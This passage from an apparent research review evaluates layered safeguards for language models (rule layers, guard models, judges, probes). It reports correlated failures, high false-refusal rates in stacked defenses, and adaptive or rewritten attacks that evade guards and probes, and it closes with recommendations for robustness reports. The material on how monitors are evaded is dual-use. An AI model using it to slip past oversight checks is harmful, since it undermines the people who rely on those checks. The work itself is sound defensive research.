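Still, Yang had too little data to establish independence. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection that covered areas they weren't designed for, such as cloud services. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about halfway between none and complete. The comparison also didn't hold false positives fixed. When Karne held them fixed, no pair of monitors beat the best single monitor when a request was flagged if either monitor in the pair flagged it.

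Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily make the whole system more accurate. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

Yang's actions didn't come from an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran automated attacks against seven defenses around Vicuna 7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. The defenses were two text filters, a guard model, two linear probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of a prompt. They first attacked each defense separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through.

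For the 15 pairs without the guard, the correlation between failures was 0.49–0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Even with no defense, two runs of the same attack on the model had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for these differences between requests lowered the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. A raw correlation between two monitors' failures is therefore weak evidence that the monitors share a flaw. Pairs with the guard had correlations of only 0.01–0.11, mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything.

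The researchers then attacked combinations of defenses directly. Without the guard, the six-layer stack let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% predicted from the separate results. Its strongest layer alone let through 65%, so the extra layers helped, but less than expected. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

The guard alone let through 3% of attacks and led to refusals of 26% of harmless requests. All seven layers together let through 2% of attacks, which isn't clearly different from 3%, but refused 83% of the harmless requests. Only 60% of those requests were refused by at least one layer when the layers were tested separately, so the layers must affect each other. A second monitor helps when it catches harmful inputs that the first one misses and adds few false positives, and only a test of the complete system can show whether it does.

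### How benchmark scores can mislead

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional or research context. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8% (with a margin of error of about 8 points).

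Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one. A guard that lets almost everything through scores much better on the public set even if its recall is the same on both. The totals imply that this happened with Llama Guard 3 8B, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 25% although it caught about 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall did drop, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

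Young suspects that some guards saw the public prompts during training but can't prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder, which would fit Karne's finding that Qwen3Guard catches blunt requests much better than indirect ones. A guard that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point across seven instruction templates, yet it dropped the most on new prompts. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template.

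*Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that five of nine lightweight guards changed their verdicts on 8–92% of malicious prompts when the prompts' form changed but their meaning stayed the same.

Scores also depend on the attacker. The guard that let through 3% of attacks in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 19% when a language model rewrote the requests, even though this attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of the prompts adapted to evade it. Its threshold was set to block about 1% of general instructions, yet it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

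The scoring rules can also change a result. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. In 50 of 112 batches for another judge, the provider served a different model version from the one requested, usually with no other sign of the change.

### What a robustness report should contain

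A robustness report for a guard, judge or probe should let readers judge how it would perform in their own system. The evidence supports including at least the following:

- Recall at a stated FPR, with the FPR measured on traffic like the operator's own. The probe that blocked 26% of a benchmark's harmless requests shows how badly a threshold can transfer.
- Recall on harmful requests that the protected model would answer. Every monitor Karne tested was worse on these than on requests the model refused.
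- Separate results for public and new prompts, with recall and FPR given separately. Accuracy alone made Llama Guard 3 8B seem to get worse on new prompts when its recall had hardly changed.
- The share of verdicts that change when only the wording does, counted separately for changes toward "safe" and toward "unsafe". Consistency training reduced one kind of change on unfamiliar styles and increased the other.
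- Results against attackers who adapt to the classifier, using more than one kind of attack. A guard's miss rate of 3% under one attack was 19% under another.
- The share of verdicts that steering flips in each direction, for inputs not used to find the vector, with the step compared to natural variation and to random directions. These results should cover every output format in use, because vectors that controlled a judge's ratings in one format often failed in another.
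- Joint misses and false positives for the complete system, including how it counts referrals to a human. Separate tests of the six-layer stack underestimated how many attacks would get through.
- The exact model version, instruction template and threshold, and the date of the last test. Fine-tuning the underlying model made about half of Duan's probes clearly worse, and Yang's provider changed model versions during the study.
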